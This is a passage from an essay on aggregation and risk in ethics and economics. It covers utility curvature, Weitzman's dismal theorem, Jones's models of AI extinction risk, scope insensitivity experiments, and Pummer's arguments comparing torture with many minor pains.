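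Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, in a comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that the large cash prizes almost always came after the small ones. In a final round with small prizes, average caution returned to about its original level. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that caution did not simply build up with practice. Holt and Laury nevertheless repeated the experiment without the fixed order and again found more caution when the real stakes were high.

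The results rule out two popular formulas. Under constant relative risk aversion, the coefficient is the same at every amount, which gives

U(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is the coefficient, and the formula becomes ln *x* when γ is 1. Multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility by the same factor, so it should change nobody's choices. Under constant absolute risk aversion, U(x) = −e^(−ax), people become more cautious as the stakes grow, but far too quickly. With *a* at 0.2, the formula predicts five safe choices at the original stakes, which is nearly right, and nine when the prizes are 20 times as large. The average was six.

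Holt and Laury therefore needed a combination of the two, which economists call the power-expo function:

U(x) = (1 − e^(−a x^(1−γ))) / a

They estimated γ at 0.269 and *a* at 0.029 and added a parameter for random error. With these estimates, the predictions are close to the averages for payoffs from a few dollars to a few hundred. Relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $3.85 to about 1.8 at $346.50.

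The extra parameter extended the range of accurate predictions to stakes 90 times larger, but Holt and Laury claimed success only for this range, and beyond it the function is no more reliable than the ones it replaced. It is bounded, and when γ is zero it has the same shape as the capped formula for lives saved. With the estimated values, $77 provides half of the greatest utility that any prize could, so someone who followed the function exactly would take $77 for certain over an even chance of a billion dollars.

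### The dismal theorem

Economists who study growth and climate change have to value the consumption of whole societies over centuries, which takes them outside the range of stakes they have tested. They usually assume constant relative risk aversion. When the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2, the utility of consumption *c* is U = −1/c. If present consumption is set at 1, its utility is −1. Doubling consumption raises utility to −0.5, and no increase can raise it above zero. Halving consumption lowers utility to −2, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Utility has an upper bound but no lower bound whenever γ is above 1.

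In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, the econometrician John Geweke (2001) showed that this makes expected utility fragile. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every value of γ. If people have to learn the mean and variance from limited data, expected utility can be minus infinity, even though the data and the most likely forecast may be the same in both cases.

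Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, developed this problem into what he called the dismal theorem. His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, future consumption is *C*, and *Y* = ln *C* is the growth between them after subtracting any damage from climate change. He calculated how much consumption people should give up now to have one more certain unit in the future. This is the expected marginal utility of future consumption, multiplied by a discount factor β for time:

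β × E[C^(−γ)] = β × E[e^(−γY)]

If *Y* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the expected value of β × e^(−γY) is β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite. But nobody knows *s*, so people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations and their prior beliefs. Averaging over the values of *s* that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly as they become more extreme than it does under the normal distribution.

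As *Y* becomes more negative, marginal utility grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of *Y*. The growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so expected marginal utility is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough, because the number of observations is always finite. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up any amount of present consumption for one more certain unit in two hundred years.

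A numerical example shows where the infinity comes from. If γ = 2 and consumption falls to e^−20 of its present level, or about two billionths, marginal utility rises to e^40 times its present value, which is more than 10^17. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability density at that point is around e^−200, so its product with marginal utility is negligible. Under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the product is more than 100 million and keeps growing as consumption falls further. Yet someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would then be living on less than a hundredth of a cent a year. Everyone would have starved long before that, and no choice anyone has made determines the utility of living on so little.

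Weitzman, who also did not take the infinity literally, proposed making the answer finite with a parameter for how much consumption people would exchange for a lower risk of losing civilisation. He conceded that the results depend critically on this parameter, which the model does not determine and is "presumably very big". For example, when γ is 2, stopping the calculation at a thousandth of present consumption limits marginal utility to a million times its present value, and stopping at a millionth limits it to a trillion times.

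In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus objected to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. He imagined a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under such a function, they should pay even if the probability of impact is 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus inferred that near-zero consumption should count as extremely but not infinitely bad.

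He also argued that fat tails produce the infinity only if they are fat enough relative to γ. To see how fat they are, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He judged that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. For falls of more than 70%, many of which came from Liberia's collapse, his estimates are much less precise but suggest a fatter tail, which would lower the γ required. Applying this evidence to a global disaster also requires extrapolation, because the national disasters left most people alive and a global one might not.

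Nordhaus also proposed that records of ancient temperatures from Antarctic ice put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman had already considered a limit on temperature and thought it would not be enough, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. Weitzman seems to have the better argument, since even with a known limit on warming, consumption could fall close to zero if the damage at 12°C were great enough.

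Nordhaus has another objection, which applies even if the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman's theorem does not include policies, and a policy's merit depends on the difference it makes. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts would be no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad they were.

Weitzman later kept his conclusion but put less weight on the proof, describing himself as far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities (Weitzman 2011). Nordhaus accepted that unlikely disasters can greatly affect the best policy even when the sums are finite. Both needed a finite value for avoiding the end of civilisation, and neither could derive it from the utility function.

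### From small risks of death to extinction

The value of a statistical life is the nearest thing to a measurement. Economists estimate it from what people pay for safety, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure American agencies use.

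Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people gives $80 quadrillion, or about 700 years of world output. But the $10 million figure describes how people trade money for very small risks of death, not the price of a life, so it can't be used for large risks, even for one person. Few people who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would accept $10 million for certain death, since they would have no use for the money. The amount they demand rises faster than the risk, and they cannot pay more than they own to avoid it.

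Extinction also involves losses that people do not consider when they buy a smoke alarm. Someone who accepts a small risk at work expects that, if they die, their children and their country will survive. Extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. Some people may think this makes it far worse than eight billion separate deaths, while others may give no weight to people who will never exist. Smoke-alarm purchases are consistent with both opinions.

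In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows how much the shape of the utility function matters, even for someone who accepts the value of life estimated from small risks. He supposes that artificial intelligence would raise consumption by 10% a year but bring a 1% risk of human extinction in each year of use. Society decides how long to use it before stopping for good. Utility has constant relative risk aversion, plus a constant for the value of being alive, and extinction has a utility of zero. Jones sets the constant so that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, in line with estimates of the value of a statistical life.

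Society should continue as long as the gain from growth exceeds the risk to everything people have. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of its present level, logarithmic utility and the value of a year of life relative to consumption are both 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* is e^4, or about 55. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and the relative value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57.

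| γ | Consumption when society stops, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A society with logarithmic utility therefore accepts a one in three chance of extinction, and one with γ = 2 accepts about one in 25. These functions are almost indistinguishable near present consumption. Both give a utility of 6 today, and a 10% increase in consumption raises it to 6.095 with logarithmic utility and 6.091 with γ = 2. They diverge at higher consumption because utility can never exceed 7 when γ is 2, while logarithmic utility has no limit. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of extinction becomes acceptable once the reward is about 400 times present consumption.

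Experiments do not determine which value of γ to use. Holt and Laury's subjects varied widely, but their coefficients centred on about 0.3 to 0.5, and they became more cautious as the real stakes rose. However, they were choosing between amounts of cash, not levels of consumption for the rest of their lives. The refusals Rabin discussed would imply values in the hundreds. Jones's range of 1 to 3 is a reasonable reading of other evidence, but the acceptable risk varies more than tenfold within that range.

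Jones also finds that people with bounded utility would accept much larger risks from artificial intelligence if it led to medical advances that greatly lengthened lives than if it only raised consumption. His model limits utility within each year but puts no similar limit on the value of living more years. Extra consumption within a year therefore soon adds almost nothing, while an extra year of life adds about as much as the year before it.

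In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considered paying to reduce the risk instead of accepting it. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. He concluded that spending at least 1% of national output each year could be justified even if future generations were given no weight. This conclusion is less sensitive to the value of extremely high consumption because it compares modest costs with deaths among people now alive. But it still treats the risk of everyone dying together as the sum of separate individual risks.

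## Whether people can judge cases with very large numbers

A direct judgement about billions of people would help to choose between curves that fit ordinary choices equally well. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make such a judgement reliably. Their view, large-number scepticism, is that people should discount intuitions about very large numbers because no one can grasp such numbers. Pummer names John Broome, Alastair Norcross, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among these sceptics. In a 2004 passage that Pummer quotes, Broome writes that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and that "these numbers are beyond intuition".

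### The sceptics' argument

Pummer sets out the argument that nobody has a reliable intuition about his comparison of torture with hangnail pains. According to this argument, a reliable intuition depends on imagining very large numbers in a way that nobody can.

The sceptics accept that people can calculate with very large numbers. About 525,000 one-minute pains make up a year of pain, and anyone can work out how many make up a billion years. But weighing torture against hangnails takes a feel for both how much more intense the torture is and how much more numerous the hangnails are. Most people have some feel for the difference in intensity. If they picture a few hundred years of hangnail pain when the case involves billions, though, they will call the torture worse without having considered the actual case.

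Sceptics can still say that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000. That follows from the principle that more pain is worse, all else being equal, and people can apply this principle without imagining seven billion pains.

The argument removes one objection to additive aggregation, that its verdict on hangnails or dust specks seems absurd, but it does not show that additive aggregation is true. Someone with no other reason for adding up harms would end up with no opinion. A sceptic also cannot appeal to the feeling that 3^^^3 specks must be worse than anything, since that is another intuition about a large number. Pummer rejects the sceptics' conclusion, arguing that people can infer from the cases they can imagine what they would think about the rest.

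Anyone fitting a curve to people's judgements needs to know in what way those judgements are unreliable. Suppose that saving a million people is worth a million times as much as saving one. If people make random errors, some will say 300,000 times as much and others three million, but a typical answer from a large group will be near the truth. If people share a bias that makes nearly all of them answer too low, asking more people won't help, but someone who knows the direction of the bias can treat the answers as a lower limit. If people have no judgement about the number, they would have given the same answer for a thousand or a billion, so their answer is no evidence about a million.

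Broome's remark implies that people have no judgement about tens of billions. Someone who pictures hundreds of years instead of billions does make a judgement, but it is biased towards seeing the hangnails as less bad than they are. The experiments do not support these two claims equally.

### A million on a line

In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), the psychologist David Landy and colleagues asked American adults to mark numbers on a line that ran from a thousand to a billion. If the line is a metre long, a million belongs about a millimetre from the end marked "a thousand". Roughly half the participants spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway along and spaced the numbers evenly within each half.

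Someone who puts a million halfway along a number line ending at a billion is treating a billion as about twice a million. The mistaken answers cluster around that point, which random error would not produce. The average of everybody's answers is about a quarter of the way along, where hardly anyone put a million. The error also affected judgements about policy, since the people who made it viewed largely ineffective political strategies more favourably than the accurate group did.

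The result is evidence of a bias in a known direction, but only in some people and only on a task that can be solved with arithmetic. The half who placed a million correctly on the line may have calculated its position, so a sceptic could still doubt that they can feel how much worse a billion pains would be than a million.

### Birds in oil ponds

Economists use a survey method called contingent valuation to estimate what people would pay to protect wildlife they will never see. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes it as a way to estimate the value people place on things simply because those things exist. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to price the damage with such a survey and hired economists to test the method.

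Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, collected 1,205 questionnaires from shoppers at two malls in and around Atlanta. Each shopper read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil along a flyway in the middle of the country, and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. The questionnaire asked for the most that the shopper's household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. Each shopper saw only one number for how many birds the nets would save a year, which was 2,000 for about a third of the shoppers, 20,000 for another third and 200,000 for the rest.

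| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The answers varied so much within each group that the survey could have missed a modest effect. The economists estimated that samples about twice as large might have made the small rise at 200,000 birds statistically significant. But if people valued each bird equally, a mean of $80 for 2,000 birds would imply $8,000 for 200,000, a difference too large for the survey to have missed through random error.

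Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited the surveys, which is a reason for caution. William Desvousges, who led the work, later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test and that the answers surprised him. The team also excluded 29% of the questionnaires, mostly because the shopper gave no figure or rejected the question. It reports that other ways of cleaning the data made no real difference.

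The questionnaire may have encouraged people to give similar answers for different numbers of birds. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1 percent" of the flyway's waterfowl, 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as about 2 percent, so a reader who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between the first two. In early trials, many people had guessed what a policy would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, so the team added a sentence to discourage this. Any shopper who still estimated the cost of the nets had no reason to care about the number of birds, because the same nets would cover the same ponds.

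Another difficulty is that each shopper saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, points out in his foreword to the 2010 edition that people in a market can compare goods, so answering the survey was harder than ordinary shopping. He cites a later comparison in which people responded more to scale when they could see several levels of damage at once.

We would expect these answers from people who made no judgement about the number. The respondents seem to have decided what saving birds from oil ponds was worth, and the number of birds hardly affected their decision. All three quantities are tiny compared with the numbers Broome worries about, and 2,000 is not much larger than the numbers Pummer thinks most people grasp fairly well. A shopper could surely have said that 200,000 dead birds are worse than 2,000, but the survey didn't include that question.

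### Lives saved from small and large disasters

When people judge programmes that save lives, they respond to the numbers, but often to the wrong one. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 undergraduates to play an official choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Rather than comparing these two directly, the students compared each with a transport scheme and an employment scheme, on a scale from −6 to 6 on which higher numbers favoured the refugees.

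The programme in the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one in the large camp −0.20. Nearly all the students then agreed that both programmes would save the same number of lives. But when asked directly about the two camps, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller one and 14% preferred the larger.

In a second experiment, 162 students considered the camps one at a time. The aid was now a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. Students who did not think the plane would save more people in a small camp chose to send it in 93% of decisions about the small camps and 59% of decisions about the large ones.

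Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, because it resembles the way people perceive light and sound. One more candle is obvious in a dim room and makes no visible difference in a bright one. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write the response *R* to *N* people in danger as

R = X × N^b

where *X* is the response to one person. If *b* is 1, this is additive aggregation. If *b* is between 0 and 1, each further victim adds less than the one before. The value of a rescue is then the badness that it removes. With *X* at 1 and *b* at one half, reducing a death toll from 11,000 to 6,500 removes about 24 units, while reducing it from 250,000 to 245,500 removes only 4.5. The same 4,500 lives count for less than a fifth as much in the larger disaster.

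For anyone who thinks that each life matters equally, this is a bias, but its direction depends on how the experimenter asks. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. In two attempts at the plane experiment, people again favoured the small camps. In three attempts at the experiment with paired programmes, people instead preferred to save 4,500 people in the larger camp. These reversed effects were not negligible. Their partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation in the answers that goes with camp size, was 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 in the original experiment. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

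The direction of the bias changes with the questionnaire, so nobody can correct for it. The replications therefore weaken the case for treating judgements about large disasters as a lower limit on the value of the lives at stake. They do not make those judgements more trustworthy, because preferring the large camp is as hard to justify as preferring the small one when both programmes save 4,500 people.

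The form of the question also affected answers within the original study. In its third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million, for each of three diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, and their median demand rose from 9,000 to 60,000 to 100,000. Another 28% asked for the same number each time, and their median was only 100. The same students then saw the three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. Most now gave the top rank to the treatment that saved the most lives, and only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved.

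Judgements of past wars show a similar change. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Their answers followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with ten times the deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the experimenters expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, practically a straight line. Dividing a toll by the length of the war turns a hard number to judge into an easy one, much as the rescue director's interviewer replaced one enormous comparison with several smaller ones.

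People also differ in how they respond to larger numbers of victims. Arithmetic of Compassion's *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (2019) reports an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno told participants about the civil war in Darfur. They found evidence that people who had suffered severe adversity could feel more compassion when there were more victims. If this is right, failing to feel more compassion for more victims is not a fixed limit of the human mind, at least at the scale of a civil war.

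### Declining value applied twice

The refugee experiments show that people sometimes give less weight to lives when there are more of them, but they don't show why. One possible reason comes from a study of how people judge well-being, *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001). Greene and Baron first asked people how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. As one would expect, changes at the high end of the scale affected the answers less than changes at the low end.

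Greene and Baron also had people rate how good each outcome would be for the individual who received it. These ratings rose more and more slowly as the money or the years increased. People then judged the distributions again, this time described by the ratings instead of by dollars or years. Their judgements showed the same decline as before, even though the ratings already took the declining value of money and years into account.

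Suppose someone rates an income of $10,000 at 40, $22,500 at 60 and $40,000 at 80, so that the rating rises with the square root of income. In one society, everybody has an income of $22,500. In another, half the people have $10,000 and half have $40,000. The second society has a higher average income, but the average rating is 60 in both because the ratings already reflect that extra money means less to the rich.

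Now describe the same societies by their ratings alone, as one where everybody is at 60 and one where half are at 40 and half at 80. People who treat ratings as they treat dollars will prefer the first. In effect, they take the square root again:

√60 = 7.75

(√40 + √80) / 2 = 7.63

They have counted the declining value of money twice. If well-being counts for less the more of it there is, then it seems the resulting value should also decline, and so on without end.

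Greene and Baron found an equivalent decline in the value people placed on further gains in ratings and in dollars, which suggests that people were applying one rule to whatever numbers they had in front of them. Giving priority to the worst-off people, which many philosophers find reasonable, would also make going from 40 to 60 matter more than going from 60 to 80, even though both people gain equally. But it should produce a gentler decline for ratings than for dollars. Someone who held this view would discount dollars at the high end both because the rich benefit less from each dollar and because their benefits matter less, and only the second reason would apply to ratings.

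The same pattern appeared with gambles in one experiment, where people were cautious about risking well-being just as they were about risking money. This would be a contradiction if the well-being ratings were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because a utility function fitted to someone's gambles already includes all their caution about risk. The ratings came from direct questions, so being cautious about them is not strictly inconsistent, but it is another sign that people treat well-being like money.

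Greene and Baron conclude that people are extending a reasonable rule of thumb too far. The rule is that each additional unit of something is worth less than the last. It works for almost everything a single person can own, since someone with nine loaves of bread has little use for a tenth. It stops working when the numbers measure how much good the bread does, because those numbers already account for the lower value of each extra loaf. Greene and Baron suggest that this mistake may explain a classic objection to utilitarianism, that it approves of unequal distributions whenever they contain more total well-being.

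Their studies concern how much each person has, not how many people there are, so applying them to lives requires a further inference. But the rule would be just as mistaken for lives. A tenth loaf matters less to someone who already has nine, but the ten-millionth victim of a disaster has not already suffered part of the harm. If a habit formed with goods like bread makes people feel that later victims add less, that feeling is a bias, and it would make any curve fitted to their answers too flat. A defender of the straight line could explain Larry D'Anna's asymptote this way, though explaining where an opinion came from does not show that it is false.

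When people compare whole populations, they sometimes follow another rule and favour the one with the higher average happiness. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, by Caviola and Greene, summarises experiments on this that Lucius Caviola and colleagues published in 2022. When everybody is equally happy, people prefer the world with more inhabitants. When happiness varies, they may prefer 1,000 people who are as happy as possible to 100,000 people who are half as happy, although the larger world contains 50 times as much happiness. People sometimes also prefer to add suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffer less than the rest, because this raises the average.

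Hardly anyone would defend that last preference after seeing that it means more suffering and nothing else. Caviola and Greene report that people rely less on averages when they think more carefully, so at least part of the effect is an error. It resembles the error Greene and Baron describe, because in both cases people apply a familiar rule where it doesn't apply.

These results, however, count against the sceptics' explanation of why people resist what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Sceptics attribute this resistance to people's inability to imagine such a large population. But people already resist the larger population when it has 100,000 members, about as many as fill a big stadium, which is well within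 what people can grasp intuitively.

### Flat valuations as real preferences

All of this assumes that it is a mistake to place about the same value on saving different numbers of birds. An economist who uses utility functions only to describe choices may reply that the shoppers were mistaken only if they were trying to value each bird equally. They may have wanted to do something for wildlife, or to be the kind of person who does. People put a coin in a collecting tin without asking how many animals it will save, and nobody thinks they have miscalculated. On this reading, the shoppers were willing to pay $80 to help at all, regardless of the number of birds.

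The refugee results allow a similar reading. An official may reasonably want to solve a camp's problem, and rescuing 4,500 people from a camp of 11,000 comes much closer to doing that than rescuing 4,500 from a much larger camp. Dickert and colleagues also mention group survival as an aim that would make proportions matter. If a camp or a people can recover only when enough of its members live, saving 4,500 may allow a small group to recover but not a much larger one.

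Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested several explanations for this insensitivity to quantity in 11 experiments. People might think of their payment as a contribution to a cause, they might be buying a warm glow (the satisfaction of having taken part), or they might set aside a limited budget for causes of a certain kind, whatever the quantity. The results were generally inconsistent with all three explanations. They fitted better with the idea that the type of good is prominent in people's minds and the quantity is not. For example, someone asked to pay to save birds from oil would choose an amount by thinking about birds dying, without considering how many.

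This counts against the preference reading, because the warm glow was the most natural explanation for such a preference. Judgements of past wars also count against it. People estimating the size of a war aren't helping anyone or buying satisfaction, yet their estimates flattened in much the same way until the experimenters changed the unit.

It is even harder to read responses as preferences about outcomes when they shrink as the number grows. Dickert and colleagues describe cases in which *b* is negative, so that two victims evoke less concern than one. They cite a study by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues in which compassion for children in need fell as soon as more than one child was in danger. If this were a preference about outcomes, rescuing two children would be worth less than rescuing one of them. People who feel this way would presumably be dismayed to be told that this is what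 they value.

Still, some insensitivity remains even when people have full information. Caviola and Greene report that most people want to give to a charity that moves them even when they know that another would do more good with the money, and that they regard such giving as morally acceptable. These donors care about something other than the size of the effect, and a function that predicts their donations should reflect this. But a utility function for outcomes needs judgements of how much worse it is when 200,000 birds die than when 2,000 do, and a donation shows only what someone wants to do with their own money.

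Researchers could separate the two readings by asking people what they would pay to save 2,000 birds, then showing them the larger numbers and letting them change their answer. People who had overlooked the quantity would have a reason to change it, and might say their first answer was a mistake, while people who simply wanted to help would not. Researchers could also ask how good it would be if somebody else saved the birds. This would remove the warm glow of taking part, which could then no longer keep answers about the same as the number of birds rises.

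The existing evidence suggests, on balance, that people respond weakly to very large numbers by mistake rather than because of their preferences. People pay more attention to the number of lives when they see several treatments side by side, their judgements of wars are more nearly proportional to the death tolls when those tolls are given as daily figures, and careful thought weakens their preference for a high average. Someone who thinks the weak response reflects a real preference can object that people making side-by-side comparisons may raise their answers only because they would look foolish giving the same figure twice. Experimenters could test this by teaching one group to place a million and a billion correctly on a line, leaving another group untaught, and then showing each person a single number of birds. If the taught group's answers rose more steeply with the number, the wish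 to look consistent would be an unlikely explanation.

Even if the shoppers' answers express exactly what they value, we can infer little from them about the extreme cases. Means of $80 and $88 fit a power curve on which *b* is about 0.02, so multiplying the number of birds by 100 adds only about 10% to the value. If the same curve applies to dust specks, and the torture is 16 trillion times as bad as a single speck, the specks become worse than the torture when their number reaches about 660 digits, which is far smaller than 3^^^3. If *b* is exactly zero, no number of specks is worse than the torture. The bird survey's 855 usable answers vary far too much for us to tell whether *b* is 0.02 or zero.

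## Two arguments from ordinary cases to extreme ones

Someone who cannot judge an extreme case directly may still be able to reason about it from cases they can judge. Pummer compares a fixed amount of torture with increasing numbers of hangnail pains and projects people's verdict beyond the numbers they can imagine. He concludes that we have a reason to think no number of hangnail pains is worse than the torture. A spectrum argument links the torture to hangnail pains by a chain of small comparisons that each seem easy to judge. Its conclusion is that some number of hangnail pains is worse. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments must be mistaken.

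### Pummer's extrapolation

Large-number sceptics think nobody can imagine billions of years of hangnail pain. Pummer grants this for the sake of argument. He argues that if we have good grounds to believe we would still call the torture worse with a better imagination, we already have a reason to believe it is worse. Similarly, someone justified in thinking that a reliable witness would confirm a story has a reason to believe the story.

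To find out what we would think, Pummer considers the claim that two years of excruciating torture are worse than X years of mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute. He starts with X at 4 and keeps doubling it until it reaches 128. We can picture 128 years of these pains as 128 people who each have them for a year. In the original case a different person feels each pain, but Pummer thinks that spreading the pains across that many people would make the claim at least as plausible. He also thinks some people can picture far more than 128 years, since football fans have a fair idea of how many people fill a stadium.

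Pummer argues that if there were some number of years at which we would start to think the hangnails worse, our confidence in the claim would fall as X approached that number. He adds that our confidence does not fall as X grows, and infers that there is no such number.

Some people may feel slightly less sure at 128 years than at 4. Pummer suspects they are really noticing that more hangnail pain is worse than less, which is true but does not imply that the hangnails could ever become as bad as the torture. He also doubts that many people lose confidence in the value of preventing a child's torture and murder when the alternative is to give ever more people one lick of a lollipop. His argument applies only to people whose confidence stays level.

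The weak point is the premise that confidence would fall, because it doesn't say by how much. Suppose that someone with unlimited imagination would change sides at a billion years, and that their confidence follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(log₁₀ X − 9))

| Years of hangnail pain | Confidence that the torture is worse |
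|---|---|
| 4 | 99.98% |
| 128 | 99.90% |
| 50,000 | 98.7% |
| 1 million | 95.3% |
| 1 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 4.7% |

Over the range that Pummer tests, confidence falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can notice so small a change in their own confidence, so a person on this curve would report no change. The curve is only an illustration. On a curve half as steep, confidence falls from 98.5% to 96.9%, which a careful person might just notice, but we cannot know how steep the curve would be for people with better imaginations than ours.

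Pummer discusses a similar problem in a footnote. If people would change their minds only at infinity, their steady confidence would be no surprise, because 128 is no closer to infinity than 4 is. He sees no reason to think they would change their minds at infinity. But their steady confidence would be almost as unsurprising if they changed their minds at a large finite number. Someone who would do so at a billion years still has 999,999,872 years to go when X reaches 128.

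Bentham's Bulldog points out that enough specks of dust are together bigger than a mountain. Anyone asked whether a mountain is bigger than 4, 8 or 128 specks would say yes each time with equal confidence, but would be wrong to conclude that no number of specks is bigger. The comparison shows that constant confidence over a short range is poor evidence for Pummer's conclusion. It does not refute that conclusion, because we know that volumes add up, whereas whether harms do is disputed.

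### Keeping the ratio fixed

Pummer considers an argument of the same form for the opposite conclusion. It may seem that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should seem worse than two seconds, and so on. If we stay equally confident as both sides grow in proportion, then about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years' worth, must be worse than two years of torture.

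Pummer replies that people become less confident as the torture gets longer. Once it lasts for minutes, hours or days, many people doubt that any number of hangnail pains would be worse, and this doubt begins while the numbers are still small enough to imagine. For example, an hour of torture is compared with 36 million hangnail pains, about as many as 68 people would have in a year at one a minute.

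People who share this reaction have good reason to reject the fixed-ratio argument, but the reaction may not depend on the number of hangnails. An hour of torture could be far more than 3,600 times as bad as a second of it, because fear and exhaustion build up. Additive aggregation allows for this, since it adds up harms to different people, not the seconds of one person's pain. The commenter on *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* who equated 10,000 specks with an "average second" of torture denied that torture adds up linearly.

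A better test would divide the torture among people as well, comparing 36 million hangnail pains with one second of torture for each of 3,600 people. If confidence fell in that series too, the result would be much more direct evidence against additive aggregation.

Pummer's original series can establish little, because even a convinced believer in additive aggregation would agree, at every step from 4 to 128, that two years of torture are worse. At the same average rate of 10,000 hangnail pains per second of torture, 128 years of hangnails are about as bad as two hours of torture. Even a year of hangnail pains for 50,000 people would be only 1/24 as bad as the two years of torture.

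Pummer says the argument becomes stronger as one tests more values of X. But people offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so we would expect their confidence to stay level at large values anyway. His argument works best as a reply to sceptics who suggest that a better imagination would change our minds, and he is right that they have given no evidence for this.

### A chain of small steps

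The philosophers Alastair Norcross, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin discussed the hangnail case or others like it in the 1990s, after Derek Parfit had explored similar chains of cases in 1984. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the premises of the spectrum argument precisely. The argument assumes a finite sequence of pain intensities that begins with torture and ends with a hangnail. Each pain is milder than the one before by a barely perceptible amount, no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain at all.

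The next premise, which Pummer calls Tradeoffs, is that however long a pain in the sequence lasts, the next, slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough. The argument also relies on transitivity, which here means that if each pain in the sequence is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first. It follows that some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

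Temkin thought doubling the duration would make up for each reduction in intensity, but he allowed that it might take three, five or ten times as long. If there are 100 steps and the duration doubles each time, the chain ends with about 2.5 × 10^30 years of hangnail pain. The reductions must not keep shrinking, or the chain may never reach the hangnail. For example, a pain that starts at 100 units and loses 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, never falls below 50.

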